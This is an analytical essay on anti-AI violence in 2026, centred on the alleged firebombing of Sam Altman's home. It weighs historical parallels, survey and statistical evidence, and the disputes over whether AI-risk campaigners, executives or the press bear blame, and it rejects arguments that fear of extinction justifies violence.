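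People may also decide that the routes are closed because someone tells them so. According to *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026), talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create desperation. The tempo problem would then arise without any institution having failed.

The local pattern in the United States doesn't fit the theory well. Opponents of data centres have more ways to pursue their aims peacefully than almost anyone else with a complaint about AI, and in November they got their way in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Yet local officials have received many of the reported threats. Veilleux-Lepage could reply that a threat follows a particular lost vote, regardless of results elsewhere, and the Indianapolis shooting did come five days after the project's approval. A proper test would take similar towns with similar projects and compare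 the number of threats where residents could vote with the number where they couldn't, but nobody has published such a test.

### The Luddites and the Swing Riots

The backlash against AI is often compared to the Luddite movement, and in some ways the comparison holds. The Luddites were skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North who destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of their campaign in 1811. They objected to employers using machinery to cut wages and make shoddy goods, not to machinery itself. Peaceful routes to change were closed to them because trade unions were illegal, hardly any workers could vote, and their petitions to Parliament failed.

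But the Luddites had no accountability gap, since they often knew whose workshop a frame stood in. They were also reacting to wages they had already lost, while much of the fear of AI concerns jobs that people still have. Breaking a frame reduced an employer's output until somebody built another. Breaking an AI company's machines achieves much less, because the company keeps copies of its models and can usually move work to another site. Bread was also very expensive in 1811 and 1812, and the war with Napoleon had ruined much of the export trade, so hungry people might have rioted even without new machines.

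Veilleux-Lepage cautiously suggests that machine-breaking receded where regulation and welfare eventually arrived, but historians disagree about this. The government also sent thousands of troops and made frame-breaking punishable by death, so the decline alone doesn't show that reform caused it.

In the Swing Riots of 1830, farm labourers across southern and eastern England smashed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Recent economic research finds that this delayed the spread of the machines in the affected counties. The case is an exception to the argument many AI-risk campaigners make that violence against a technology can't hold it back.

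The exception depends on the machine. A threshing machine stood in a barn, saved the farmer a modest sum, and could make him a target for arson by his neighbours. Going back to threshing by hand was cheap. None of this applies to a company that expects enormous profits from AI and has data centres in several countries. The labourers also suffered severely for the delay, as the courts had 19 people hanged and sent nearly 500 to Australia.

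### Kaczynski and the Earth Liberation Front

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995. His victims included computer scientists, geneticists and airline staff. He believed that the industrial system was beyond human control and that people were not suited to living in it. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, calls him the ideological forefather of modern anti-technology extremism.

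The alleged attack on Altman resembles Kaczynski's attacks in its choice of target. Kaczynski blamed an entire system and attacked individuals, most of whom he had never met, as its representatives. Their aims differ, however, at least on the public evidence. Kaczynski wanted to end industrial society, which he thought nobody could reform, while someone who fears extinction from AI could have no objection to other technology, such as electricity or antibiotics.

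Kaczynski is also poor evidence for any theory about social conditions. Over those 17 years the United States went through recessions, booms and the arrival of the personal computer, and he continued his bombings throughout, living almost entirely alone in a cabin in Montana. Millions of others lived through the same changes, so if conditions explained his violence, there should have been many more like him.

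The Earth Liberation Front was a loose movement whose small cells burned logging offices, a ski resort and car dealerships from the mid-1990s. The FBI attributed more than 600 criminal acts and over $43 million in damage between 1996 and 2002 to it and the allied Animal Liberation Front. The Earth Liberation Front's targets spread from logging to research on genetically modified crops, which shows that a group can carry a grievance from one technology to another. Environmental activists might similarly add data centres to their existing targets, and the Berlin statement suggests that someone already has.

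The comparison does not hold for the risk to people. The Earth Liberation Front told its members to take precautions against harming anyone, and its arsons killed nobody. The two American attacks of April 2026 were on homes, where people might have been asleep. The group's cells also relied on trusted friends and on spokespeople who publicised their attacks, and neither the suspect nor the gunman in the April attacks is known to have had similar support.

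American environmentalists in the 1990s had elections, powerful lawyers and some of the best-funded campaign groups in the country, but the arsonists among them decided these were useless. Veilleux-Lepage's theory allows for this, because he says what matters is how people experience a grievance. But while an outsider can nearly always find after an attack that the attacker had lost faith in institutions, it is much harder to predict which of the many people who have lost faith will attack.

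Veilleux-Lepage thinks the nearest parallel to AI is more recent. In spring 2020, people who believed that 5G phone signals spread Covid-19 attacked about 90 masts in Britain. They had no organisation and needed no long ideological education, only an online story and a mast within reach. But masts are much easier to reach than the inside of a data centre, and Britain was in lockdown at the time. The 5G belief was also false, while some of the harms people blame on AI are well documented. That could make hostility to AI last longer, or give people something concrete to take to a court or regulator.

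### Technologies that people did not attack

Researchers chose all these examples because violence occurred, so the examples alone can't show whether fast and unfair technological change tends to cause violence. Finding out also requires looking at similar changes that didn't lead to violence.

Container shipping eliminated most traditional dock work within a generation. Dockers fought it mainly with strikes, and on the American west coast their union negotiated guaranteed pay in exchange for accepting the machines. This fits the theory, since the dockers had a peaceful way to pursue their grievance and used it.

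The conditions Veilleux-Lepage describes can exist for a decade without producing widespread violence. American manufacturing lost more than five million jobs between 2000 and 2010 through automation and foreign competition, and whole towns suffered with very little help. Responsibility was spread across trade negotiators, shareholders and consumers, which left a large accountability gap. Voters punished politicians, but no wave of attacks on factories or executives followed. Perhaps the change was too slow, or the people responsible were too far away.

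### From opinion to action

Veilleux-Lepage relies on two older accounts of radicalisation to explain how a widely shared grievance can produce a single attacker. In 2005 the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam compared radicalisation to a staircase that narrows as it rises. Everyone who feels unfairly treated stands on the ground floor, and nearly everyone stays there. Some climb because they see no fair way to improve their position. Higher up, they settle on an enemy to blame, come to see violence as moral and join a group that divides the world into "us" and "them". On the top floor they overcome the ordinary inhibition against killing.

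Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, who study the psychology of terrorism, dispute the idea that there is a single route to violence. They distinguish the radicalisation of opinion from the radicalisation of action. A person may believe all their life that violence is justified without ever attending a march, while another may join a violent group to follow a brother or friend, or for the excitement, and adopt its opinions afterwards.

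The staircase model suits organisations that recruit and train people, and there is no sign that such an organisation was involved in the known attacks over AI. Stop AI had warned Altman's alleged attacker not to discuss violence, and unless police find that somebody helped him, he had no group to lead him through the model's final stages. His lawyers say he was in acute psychosis, which neither model explains well. McCauley and Moskalenko's distinction between radical opinions and radical action is more useful here, because almost all the data on hostility to AI concern opinions.

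### Fear of technology and support for violence

The most direct evidence comes from a 2026 study of American adults in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence*. GNET quotes the study as finding "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence". In such research, "robust" normally means that a link holds when the researchers change their statistical model, though the link may still be small.

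An association also doesn't show what causes what. Fear of technology might make people more tolerant of violence. A general distrust of elites might produce both, or people who already think society is collapsing might see AI as further evidence. Loneliness could also play a part. In *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S*, an article for Gallup, Maese and Ritter report that views on political violence are tied to feelings of social isolation. Lonely people may well also be uneasy about machines that imitate companionship.

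Fear of AI and support for political violence seem to have moved in opposite directions in 2026. If growing fear of AI were a major cause of support for violence, the two would probably have risen together. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose by eight points between 2025 and 2026. Support for political violence fell, according to a UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention preprint on mid-2026 surveys. *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reports that willingness to commit physical harm also fell across the political spectrum before the midterm elections.

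Fearful people could still be more tolerant of violence than their neighbours, even if everyone is becoming less tolerant. Politics outside AI surely affects the national figure far more than AI does, but the figure suggests that the backlash against AI has not made Americans in general more tolerant of violence.

Support for political violence rose slightly in 2025. *Views on Democracy and Political Violence in the United States in 2025*, a UC Davis study led by Garen Wintemute, surveyed 8,248 people and found that 35.6% thought violence was usually or always justified to advance at least one of 20 political objectives, up from 32.3% in 2024. The share who were highly willing to commit political violence themselves did not change.

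### Why attitudes predict attacks poorly

Much of a figure like 35.6% comes from how the question is asked. Someone who rejects violence for 19 objectives and accepts it for one counts as a supporter. Maese and Ritter report that when Gallup simply asked whether it is ever acceptable to use violence to achieve a political goal, only 16% said it is "sometimes OK".

Survey respondents also interpret survey questions differently from the researchers. In Ohio State University's *Do Americans really support political violence?*, an AI interviewer asked respondents follow-up questions. Many had taken "use of force" to mean legal action, the removal of a president or a non-violent role for the military. A survey that records only the first answer counts these people as supporters of violence.

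Far more people approve of political violence than are willing to take part in it. Pear's *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* analyses answers that 8,620 American adults gave UC Davis in 2022. Between 35% and 50% of Republicans, depending on how strongly they identified with their party, and about a quarter of Democrats thought violence was justified for at least one of 17 objectives. Fewer than 3% of all respondents were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for political purposes, with no significant difference between the parties. Fewer than 2% thought it very likely that they would shoot anyone.

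The 3% of adults who say they are willing to threaten or hurt someone far outnumber the attacks. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from ISD, a research organisation that tracks extremism, classes seven incidents, or 9% of its total, as driven by personal grievance, which implies about 78 plots and attacks that year for all causes combined. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so 3% would be about eight million people, or around 100,000 for every plot or attack. For each plot or attack, more than a million people would think violence is justified for some objective.

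This is why a survey can't pick out attackers. Even if fear of technology doubled a person's chance of carrying out an attack, which would be a large effect, a chance of one in several million would still be negligible after doubling. Police who investigated everyone afraid of AI would spend nearly all their time on people who would never carry out an attack.

In an Emerson College poll taken about a week after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing at least somewhat acceptable. If that share held for the whole age group, it would be around 20 million people. Millions of them presumably had a grievance against a health insurer, and guns are widely available in the US, but attacks on executives remained very rare.

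Support for political violence also shifts over time. Between 2022 and 2023, it fell among 19.9% of the people UC Davis surveyed and rose among 14.2%, so about a third changed their position within a year. An attacker, by contrast, may need to stay committed for weeks or months.

Supporting violence and committing it don't seem to have the same causes. *What Predicts Support for Political Violence?* reanalyses studies from 1995 to 2025 and finds little sign that gender affects support for violence, although men commit most of it. Young adults were the most likely to support violence in many recent surveys, particularly American ones. They also responded by far the most when experimenters tried to reduce support in the United States and increase it in India. Messages can therefore change what young people say about violence, but experiments can hardly test whether they change what anyone does,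 since no ethical researcher would try to produce an attack.

### How much a few attacks can show

The alternative is to study attacks directly. In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, McCabe (2026) considers the record of anti-AI violence and the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. This approach is difficult because the record is so short. In the United States, only two attacks on people in 2026 had an apparent motive connected to AI, those on Altman's and Gibson's homes.

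Two attacks are weak evidence about whether a message has increased violence, as a worked example shows. Suppose a country would average one attack a year without some message, such as a popular book or series of speeches, and the message doubles that average to two. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when rare events happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k attacks is λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

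Now suppose that two attacks happen.

| | Average of one attack a year | Average of two attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of no attacks | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Probability of exactly two attacks | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Two attacks are only about one and a half times as likely if the message doubled the rate as they are if it had no effect. Someone who started at a 50% chance that the message had doubled the rate should now move to 60%, and a sceptic who started at 10% should move to 14%. They would still disagree about as much as before, though both would be reasoning correctly.

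A year without attacks would also prove little. Even at the doubled rate, about one year in seven would have none, and people might wrongly conclude that the message was harmless. It would take something like eight years, with 16 attacks in total, for the evidence to favour the higher rate by about 20 to 1. A lot else would change in that time, including AI itself, so even a proven increase wouldn't show that the message had caused it. Real attacks may also inspire copycats, and a cluster of attacks that aren't independent is even weaker evidence about the message.

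Researchers have recently had this argument over a much larger dataset. An earlier CSIS study, which McCabe co-wrote, covered 750 American attacks and plots from 1994 to mid-2025. It found that far-left attacks had overtaken far-right ones for the first time in more than three decades, according to The Week's *Political violence*. The claim about 2025 rested on five far-left incidents in six months, so the size of the full dataset does little to support it. Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, accused the study of "fatal analytic flaws". Insight Threat Intelligence's *Is left-wing terrorism on the rise in the US?* was less critical of the data but noted that the study reported no tests of statistical significance.

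ISD found a similar rise for the whole of 2025, with seven incidents linked to traditionally left-wing causes, up from two in 2024. If the underlying rate had been the same in both years, seven or more of the nine incidents would fall in the second year about 9% of the time. So the rise is probably real, but chance could still explain it, even though the count more than tripled. There have not yet been that many violent incidents over AI.

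Counting threats instead of attacks would give researchers more cases, but changes in reporting affect threat counts much more than attack counts. For now, researchers are likely to learn more from the details of individual cases than from totals. A trial could establish what a defendant read, whom he talked to and when he decided to act, and psychiatric evidence could show how far illness shaped his reasons. These details could show whether a particular message influenced him, though they would not give a national rate.

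## Who is blamed for the violence, and how well the arguments hold

People began assigning blame for the attack on Sam Altman's home long before any court could establish what the accused man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had read or believed. On the day of the attack, Altman pointed to a magazine article. Two days later a White House adviser blamed people who warn of extinction, and journalists soon blamed Altman and his fellow executives in turn.

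### Cause, foreseeability and blame

Accusations like these usually conflate several claims. Saying that words caused an attack means that it would have been less likely without them. It doesn't establish that the speaker could have foreseen an attack or did anything wrong.

Suppose a newspaper accurately reports that a factory has poisoned a town's water, and a reader burns down the owner's house. The report helped cause the fire, and a thoughtful editor might have foreseen trouble. But few people would blame the newspaper, though they might if it had invented the story or printed the owner's address.

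Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, makes a similar distinction. He thinks people aren't morally responsible when their words provoke someone into an act they neither supported nor meant to encourage, and that holding them legally responsible would threaten liberal democracy. But he considers it healthy to argue about which kinds of speech make violence more likely, because conscientious speakers can then change their wording. He also accepts that some lawful speech deserves moral condemnation.

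### The case against AI-risk campaigners

The best-known accusation came from Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI. He wrote on X on 12 April that condemning the attack was not enough and that "doomers" should look hard at "what they have helped incite". Feiner, in *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world*, quotes him calling the attack the "logical outcome" of the claim that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence, a reference to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

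OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, was vaguer, saying that when people put some of these ideas out there, "they do have consequences" (Angelo, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, 2026). The investor Marc Andreessen went furthest. According to The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026), he said that people who preach an apocalypse cult are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence.

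*From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, by Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, is the most detailed version. Tan calls the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology with more than $1 billion behind it, and he also blames newspapers and politicians for making the ideology respectable. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, of the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if someone turns to extreme action after hearing Yudkowsky and others say repeatedly that humanity is about to die out.

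These critics make two different arguments, sometimes in the same paragraph. Weiss-Blatt argues that frightening forecasts push anxious or unwell people towards violence, whatever the forecasters intend, and she accepts that the campaigners she criticises don't call for it. Krishnan's phrase "logical outcome" suggests the second argument, that anyone who really believes the forecast ought to approve of violence. Evidence for the first argument doesn't support the second, because a forecast could unsettle an unwell person without giving anyone a good reason to attack.

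### Whether warnings push unstable people to act

Moreno-Gama's case is the best evidence for the psychological argument. He joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years before the attack, and Tan reports that he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" there, after a war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. In late 2025 he recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In January an account in his name on the newsletter site Substack described extinction as "nearly certain" and said people must "deal with the threat first and ask questions later". An FBI official said in April that investigators still had work to do on the Substack material, but the posts are consistent with the document police found on him, which was also about extinction.

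All of this shows what he feared, but not what caused the fear. Mowshowitz points out that nobody knows how much PauseAI's rhetoric influenced him and how much an existing fear drew him to the server. He had joined the server well over a year before the book came out, so the book can't have started his interest, though it may have strengthened it. Many thousands of other people read the same book and posts without hurting anyone. His lawyers say he was in acute psychosis.

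If the prosecution's account is right, the warnings probably shaped his choice of target, since a man with no fear of AI would have little reason to travel from Texas to Altman's house. It is much harder to say whether he would have been violent towards someone else without the warnings.

Critics had made the psychological argument before April. After OpenAI locked down its offices over alleged threats by Stop AI's co-founder, Sam Kirchner, Techdirt reported earlier statements in which he justified almost anything he did because he believed OpenAI was going to kill everyone. City Journal argued more mildly that the movement's ideas gave one man's fixation "a moral rationale". It also credited Stop AI with publicising his disappearance and alerting the police. *You can't trust violence* mentions that its writer, a campaigner against AI risk, also phoned the companies' security teams about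 him. These warnings are evidence that the campaigners were not indifferent to violence.

Abrams argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and start to see extreme measures as reasonable. She compares the effect to Islamic State's use of apocalyptic prophecy. She also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group whose leader had come to see AI as a threat and to embrace violence, and she ties them to six deaths. The dead include a landlord and a US border agent, so the example is little evidence about the danger to people who build AI. Islamic State also told its followers to kill, whereas the AI-risk groups tell theirs not to.

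### What PauseAI did about the suspect

Tan's most damaging factual claim is that Moreno-Gama held six "community roles" in PauseAI. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he had no role, joined no campaigns and attended no events. Tan and PauseAI may mean different things by "role". On the chat service Discord, a role is a tag on a user's name, and many servers let people pick their own tags to show their country or interests. Six self-chosen tags would mean very little. Tan calls the roles "credentialed", which would require PauseAI to have chosen him for them, but he gives no evidence that it did.

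The two accounts also differ over his messages. Tan says PauseAI deleted them after the attack. PauseAI says a moderator began removing them, as is normal when banning someone, but stopped once the group realised that investigators might need them. It adds that moderators had earlier warned him about one ambiguous message. Tan's article doesn't mention that warning. Tan also alleges that moderators once deleted a post in which another member warned about violent rhetoric on the server. PauseAI doesn't address this allegation in its statement, and if true, it should worry the group more than the rest of Tan's case.

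PauseAI's main defence is that groups like it make violence less likely. Without them, it argues, people would still be frightened, but they would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. This argument is plausible and fits the survey evidence that people who give up on politics become more supportive of violence, but one case can't test it. The accused man spent two years on the server and received a warning there, but he never took up any of the peaceful work that is supposed to make violence less likely.

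Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued that activism by non-experts now adds little, because experts are already talking about the risks, while it could lead to an outbreak of violence, according to The AI Daily Brief. His argument holds only if experts can change policy on their own, which PauseAI denies.

Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, took a position between the two. He told the Washington Post, in a report The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, that it was inappropriate to blame the AI safety community. But he said the community has to work actively to prevent radicalisation, because people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. His position seems right to the extent that a group can foresee a risk without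 having done anything wrong so far.

### The idea or the tone

Some critics want campaigners to stop saying that AI could end humanity. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Shoshana Weissmann wrote that people "promoting the idea" were contributing to the violence and that "it has to stop". She offered no argument that the idea was false.

Another user said such demands imply either that no new technology could ever threaten humanity's existence, or that one could and nobody is allowed to say so.

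Yudkowsky replies in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a movement's leaders should ask their followers to behave, but that nobody can expect this to work every time, because some people in any population are mentally ill. He argues that society shouldn't let "any madman" decide which important subjects everyone else may discuss, and that the case for open discussion gets stronger as AI gets more dangerous.

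Whether the warnings deserve blame therefore depends partly on whether they are reasonable. If the danger is real, silence could do vastly more harm than the occasional attack, but someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see only the harm of speaking. Krishnan and Tan in effect assume their side of that dispute, and they would do better to argue for it.

None of this protects every way of putting the warning. Mowshowitz, who shares the fear of extinction, wants his own side to give up the following, even where the speaker thinks the words are accurate:

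- calling people "murderers" or "evil"
- calling them "mass murderers" or "child murderers", which he thinks is worse still
- responding to violence with some form of "what did you expect"
- saying that AI companies "brought this on themselves"
- calling violence the "inevitable result" of nobody stopping the companies

He would keep estimates of the probability of doom, and statements of the form "if X happens, Y will follow" when the speaker really thinks Y is very likely. He also defends describing Anthropic's Mythos, a model that proved unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, as a "weapon of mass destruction". Tan cites PauseAI's use of that phrase as evidence of extremism. Tan also quotes an unnamed PauseAI leader as saying that an Anthropic researcher "deserves whatever is coming to her". The two would presumably agree in objecting to this remark, since it is about a person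 and adds nothing to the case for a pause.

Mowshowitz even objects to PauseAI describing itself as "that peaceful path". He thinks such talk raises tensions for little gain. Saying that there would be violence without PauseAI can sound like a threat to someone who already distrusts the group, though PauseAI obviously meant it as reassurance.

Some campaigners find these limits hard to accept. A commenter under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* asked why people shouldn't morally judge those advancing the technology if the danger is high and knowable. A possible reply is that people can make such judgements without announcing them to an anxious audience. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom some campaigners have called a murderer and a traitor, thinks the problem is the certainty of the forecasts. He compared the movement's condemnations of violence to the "this is not financial advice"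 disclaimer on stock tips.

### Whether anyone could disprove "stochastic terrorism"

Stochastic terrorism is the disputed idea that hostile public speech makes violence by some unknown listener likely, even if the speaker tells nobody to act. A pseudonymous X user called Tenobrus, whom Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky cite with approval, called the term "unfalsifiable" and noted that American politicians on the left and right had used it against each other.

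He is right about how people usually apply it to a single attack. If the attacker quoted the speaker, that seems to prove the charge. If he had never heard of the speaker, an accuser can still say the speaker helped create the climate. An accuser can also make the charge against almost anyone, because there is no limit on what counts as hostile speech. Moreno-Gama's case has led to accusations against campaigners, executives and a magazine.

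Researchers could in principle test the general claim that hostile speech makes attacks more frequent, by checking whether attacks increase when such speech does, or whether people who hear more of it commit more of them. But with one or two attacks a year, they would need about eight years of data even to detect a doubling. The claim is untested for now, and people who confidently apply it to one case are guessing.

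Another user answered Tenobrus by quoting "who will rid me of this troublesome priest", the question Henry II of England supposedly asked before four of his knights murdered Thomas Becket in 1170. Tenobrus replied that this was plain incitement. According to the legend, Henry gave no order, but he was speaking to armed men who hoped to please him. The relationship between speaker and listener matters a good deal, and no campaigner is known to have had comparable authority over a man who posted 34 messages in two years.

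### Whether believing the warnings implies approving of violence

Jordan Schachtel gives the fullest version of the logical argument in Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*. He grants that campaigners' condemnations of violence seem sincere. But he asks what moral framework lets someone who expects extinction do no more than write articles, and what campaigners would do if democracy proved too slow. Set out as steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

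1. Unless someone stops the AI companies, they will probably kill everyone.
2. People may use force against anyone who is about to kill others, even by accident.
3. Attacking the people who run AI companies would be force of that kind.
4. So anyone who believes step 1 must approve of attacking them.

Step 2 leaves out the limits that law and ordinary morality put on defensive force. The force must be necessary, meaning that nothing less harmful would work, it must have a reasonable chance of preventing the harm, and it must be proportionate to that harm. Step 3 holds only if an attack would meet all three conditions.

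The argument relies on proportion. Almost any lesser harm looks small compared with eight billion deaths, which is why the conclusion seems so hard to reject.

The necessity argument fails while lawful means remain open. In 2026 campaigners could lobby, march and vote, a bill to ban superintelligence was before Congress, and by September the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Schachtel fairly asks what happens if all that fails, but the failure of lawful methods wouldn't make unlawful ones work.

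The argument fails most clearly on the chance of success, because the industry can replace anyone an attacker removes. Yudkowsky writes that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would fire and replace him. He compares violence to a parent killing puppies because a child has cancer, which wouldn't cure the child however certain the diagnosis. He also recalls that people in 1945 who expected nuclear weapons to spread and kill their families worked for international controls, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove they meant it.

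A reader objected that the puppies are a poor comparison because an attacker will see Altman as part of the cause, and suggested instead someone who kills cigarette smokers to stop a daughter's cancer from returning. That comparison is better because it keeps the attacker's real mistake, which is to assume that harming someone connected with the danger reduces it.

### The utilitarian version

Schachtel aims his argument particularly at utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences. For a strict utilitarian the separate conditions collapse into one sum. Let N be the number of lives at stake, Δp the change an attack would make to humanity's chance of survival, and h the number of lives the attack itself would cost. The attack saves lives on average only if

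N × Δp > h

With eight billion lives at stake, even a tiny increase in the chance of saving them would outweigh one death, which makes the argument look alarming. But an attack could also reduce that chance. Soares, who wrote that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones," argued after the attack that if people kill for a cause, leaders who support it feel like cowards giving in to terrorists. David Krueger of Evitable thought terrorism would discredit the movement and justify a crackdown on dissent. If they are right, an attack makes a treaty less likely, and the more lives are at stake, the greater the expected harm.

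Nobody could measure an effect of one part in billions, whether helpful or harmful. A person who claims that such a tiny benefit justifies a killing has no evidence that the benefit exists, and desperate people are especially bad judges of such claims.

The evidence from other movements mostly supports Soares, with some uncertainty. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who had reviewed the research on protest, gave a 90% chance that peaceful protests work, an 80% chance that violent ones don't, and only a 40% chance that violent ones backfire. Another replied that successful violent groups frighten people out of calling them violent, and that few researchers want to publish a paper saying violence works. *You can't trust violence* adds that the best-known studies, by Erica Chenoweth, looked at campaigns for independence or regime change, whereas AI-risk campaigners want one policy.

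This uncertainty is a reason not to rest the whole case against violence on whether it works, as several critics think campaigners do. When a journalist asked Yudkowsky why he wasn't attacking data centres, he replied by asking whether anyone reading a headline about such an attack would conclude that AI had been stopped. Tan quotes this reply and infers that Yudkowsky's restraint is only strategic. XLR8Harder, a pseudonymous accelerationist, likewise said that believing violence doesn't work is different from not wanting it.

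The distinction is real, but Tan's inference doesn't hold. A person who gives one reason against murder may have others. Yudkowsky has also argued that people deceive themselves so easily about the greater good that they should follow rules against killing even when breaking them seems justified. Mowshowitz finds the demand for ever more explicit disavowals absurd.

Other movements show that people can hold such a belief without concluding that violence is justified. Tens of millions of Americans think abortion kills a child, and nearly all of them oppose shooting doctors. Their opposition doesn't have to come from cowardice or from lying about what they believe. A few people who bombed clinics and killed staff did use the belief as an excuse, saying they were preventing murder.

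Tan reports that Moreno-Gama described himself as a consequentialist in a college English assignment and gave "very little credence to intentions". If he later reasoned his way to the attack, he may have made the same mistake as Schachtel. It's odd that critics repeat the argument so confidently in public, since it could move only people who already believe step 1 to violence. Mowshowitz sees the argument as a trap for campaigners, because critics can call those who approve of violence dangerous and those who condemn it insincere.

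Yudkowsky also argues that even if a belief did justify violence, that wouldn't make it false. Whether advanced AI would kill everyone depends on how such systems behave, not on whether the answer is politically convenient.

### Altman and the New Yorker profile

A few days before the attack, the New Yorker published Ronan Farrow's investigation into whether the public could trust Altman, based on more than a hundred interviews. Some interviewees who had worked with him described him as deceptive.

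Altman responded to the attack in a blog post, quoted at length in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He included a photograph of his husband and child, which he hoped would deter the next attacker. "Words have power too," he wrote, before mentioning an "incendiary article" about him. He said someone had told him the day before that the article made things more dangerous for him at a time of great anxiety about AI. He had brushed this aside, but now he was awake in the night and thinking he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

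He never said outright that the article caused the attack, but most readers took him to mean it. The Spokesman-Review reports that after an editor at Transformer pointed out the implication, he called "incendiary" a bad choice of word and said he wished he hadn't used it. The same post apologised for past mistakes, said that fear of AI was "justified" and welcomed good-faith criticism, so it was hardly a sustained attack on the press.

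Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, defended journalists in Platformer. He wrote that public disdain for AI "was not invented by journalists" but came partly from the people building it, who had spent a decade calling it imminent and dangerous. Newton stressed that Altman did not deserve to be attacked, but he couldn't see what calming the debate would mean when the executives still expected enormous changes.

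The facts don't support blaming the profile. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama had planned the attack for weeks, and the article was only days old. It was about Altman's honesty, while the document police found was about extinction. The Decoder first relayed Altman's suspicion of the profile, but the evidence changed quickly, and it updated the story as *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears*. The article could conceivably have affected the timing, but even then, people should accept some risk for accurate investigations of very powerful men, as with the poisoned water.

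Critics had a much better case against the San Francisco Standard. When it reported gunfire near Altman's house two days later, it printed his address and a picture of the exterior. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon suggested that earlier coverage giving the address had helped cause this second incident, though OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated. Printing the address of someone whose house had just been firebombed was obviously dangerous, whatever the cause of the shooting, and readers did not need to know it.

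### Company forecasts and ignored complaints

The accusations against the companies also vary. Some critics say executives spread the fear of extinction they now complain about. Others, including the experts Combs cites, say people become desperate when they hear that AI and the disruption it brings are inevitable.

Gizmodo argues that the executives "were the doomers" for as long as it suited them. Om Malik, in Om.co's *Eat your words* (2026), says Lehane was blaming somebody else, as political operatives always do. The AI Daily Brief quotes a user who thought the industry had spent years telling people that AI would make them unnecessary. It also cites research in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* finding that expected economic decline motivates political violence more than present poverty or inequality does. If that is right, a confident forecast that half of office jobs will disappear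 could contribute to violence before anyone loses a job.

Critics add that the companies have blocked the peaceful alternatives. Newton cites OpenAI's lobbying against a Californian safety bill, which the governor then vetoed, and its efforts to weaken the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. Wright points to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes regulation and the candidates who support it. He says OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave it $50 million. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, puts the gift at $25 million. Wright doesn't hold Brockman responsible for the firebomb, but he sees no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight as a cause than the perception that rich men are keeping those arguments from a fair hearing.

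Lubrano told Goldman that ignoring today's complaints could push a few people towards violence, as happened with the Luddites, but that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups.

Lehane answered that the industry needs to do "a much better job" of explaining how AI will help people and their families. He criticised extreme optimists as well as "doomers", and said that many dramatic predictions had not come true. Angelo found some support for this in a survey published in February, in which most of the 6,000 executives reported little effect from AI on their operations. In a statement quoted by KTVZ, OpenAI said that getting AI right means working "through the democratic process". The company also says that it has never funded Leading the Future and that the group does not speak for it.

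The reply about better explanations misses part of the complaint, because someone who expects to lose a job may understand the benefits of AI and still doubt that they will get any of them. A stronger defence of the companies, which Newton partly makes, is that the executives seem to have believed their warnings. If they did, honesty required them to say so, just as it does for Yudkowsky. The companies' lobbying was also lawful, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement in the same blog post that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies.

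### How the charges fit the two attacks

Moreno-Gama denies the state charges, and police have not publicly identified a suspect in the shooting at the home of Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson. Any conclusion about how well the arguments over blame fit these cases is therefore provisional.

| Alleged influence | Attack on Altman's home | Shooting at Gibson's home |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' warnings of extinction | Good fit with the document and with the suspect's online history | No sign of it; the note read only "No Data Centers" |
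| Executives' warnings of extinction | Possible, since the message is much the same | No sign of it |
| The New Yorker profile | Poor fit with the alleged weeks of planning and with the stated motive | No sign of it |
| Forecasts of job loss | No sign of it in the published evidence | No sign of it |
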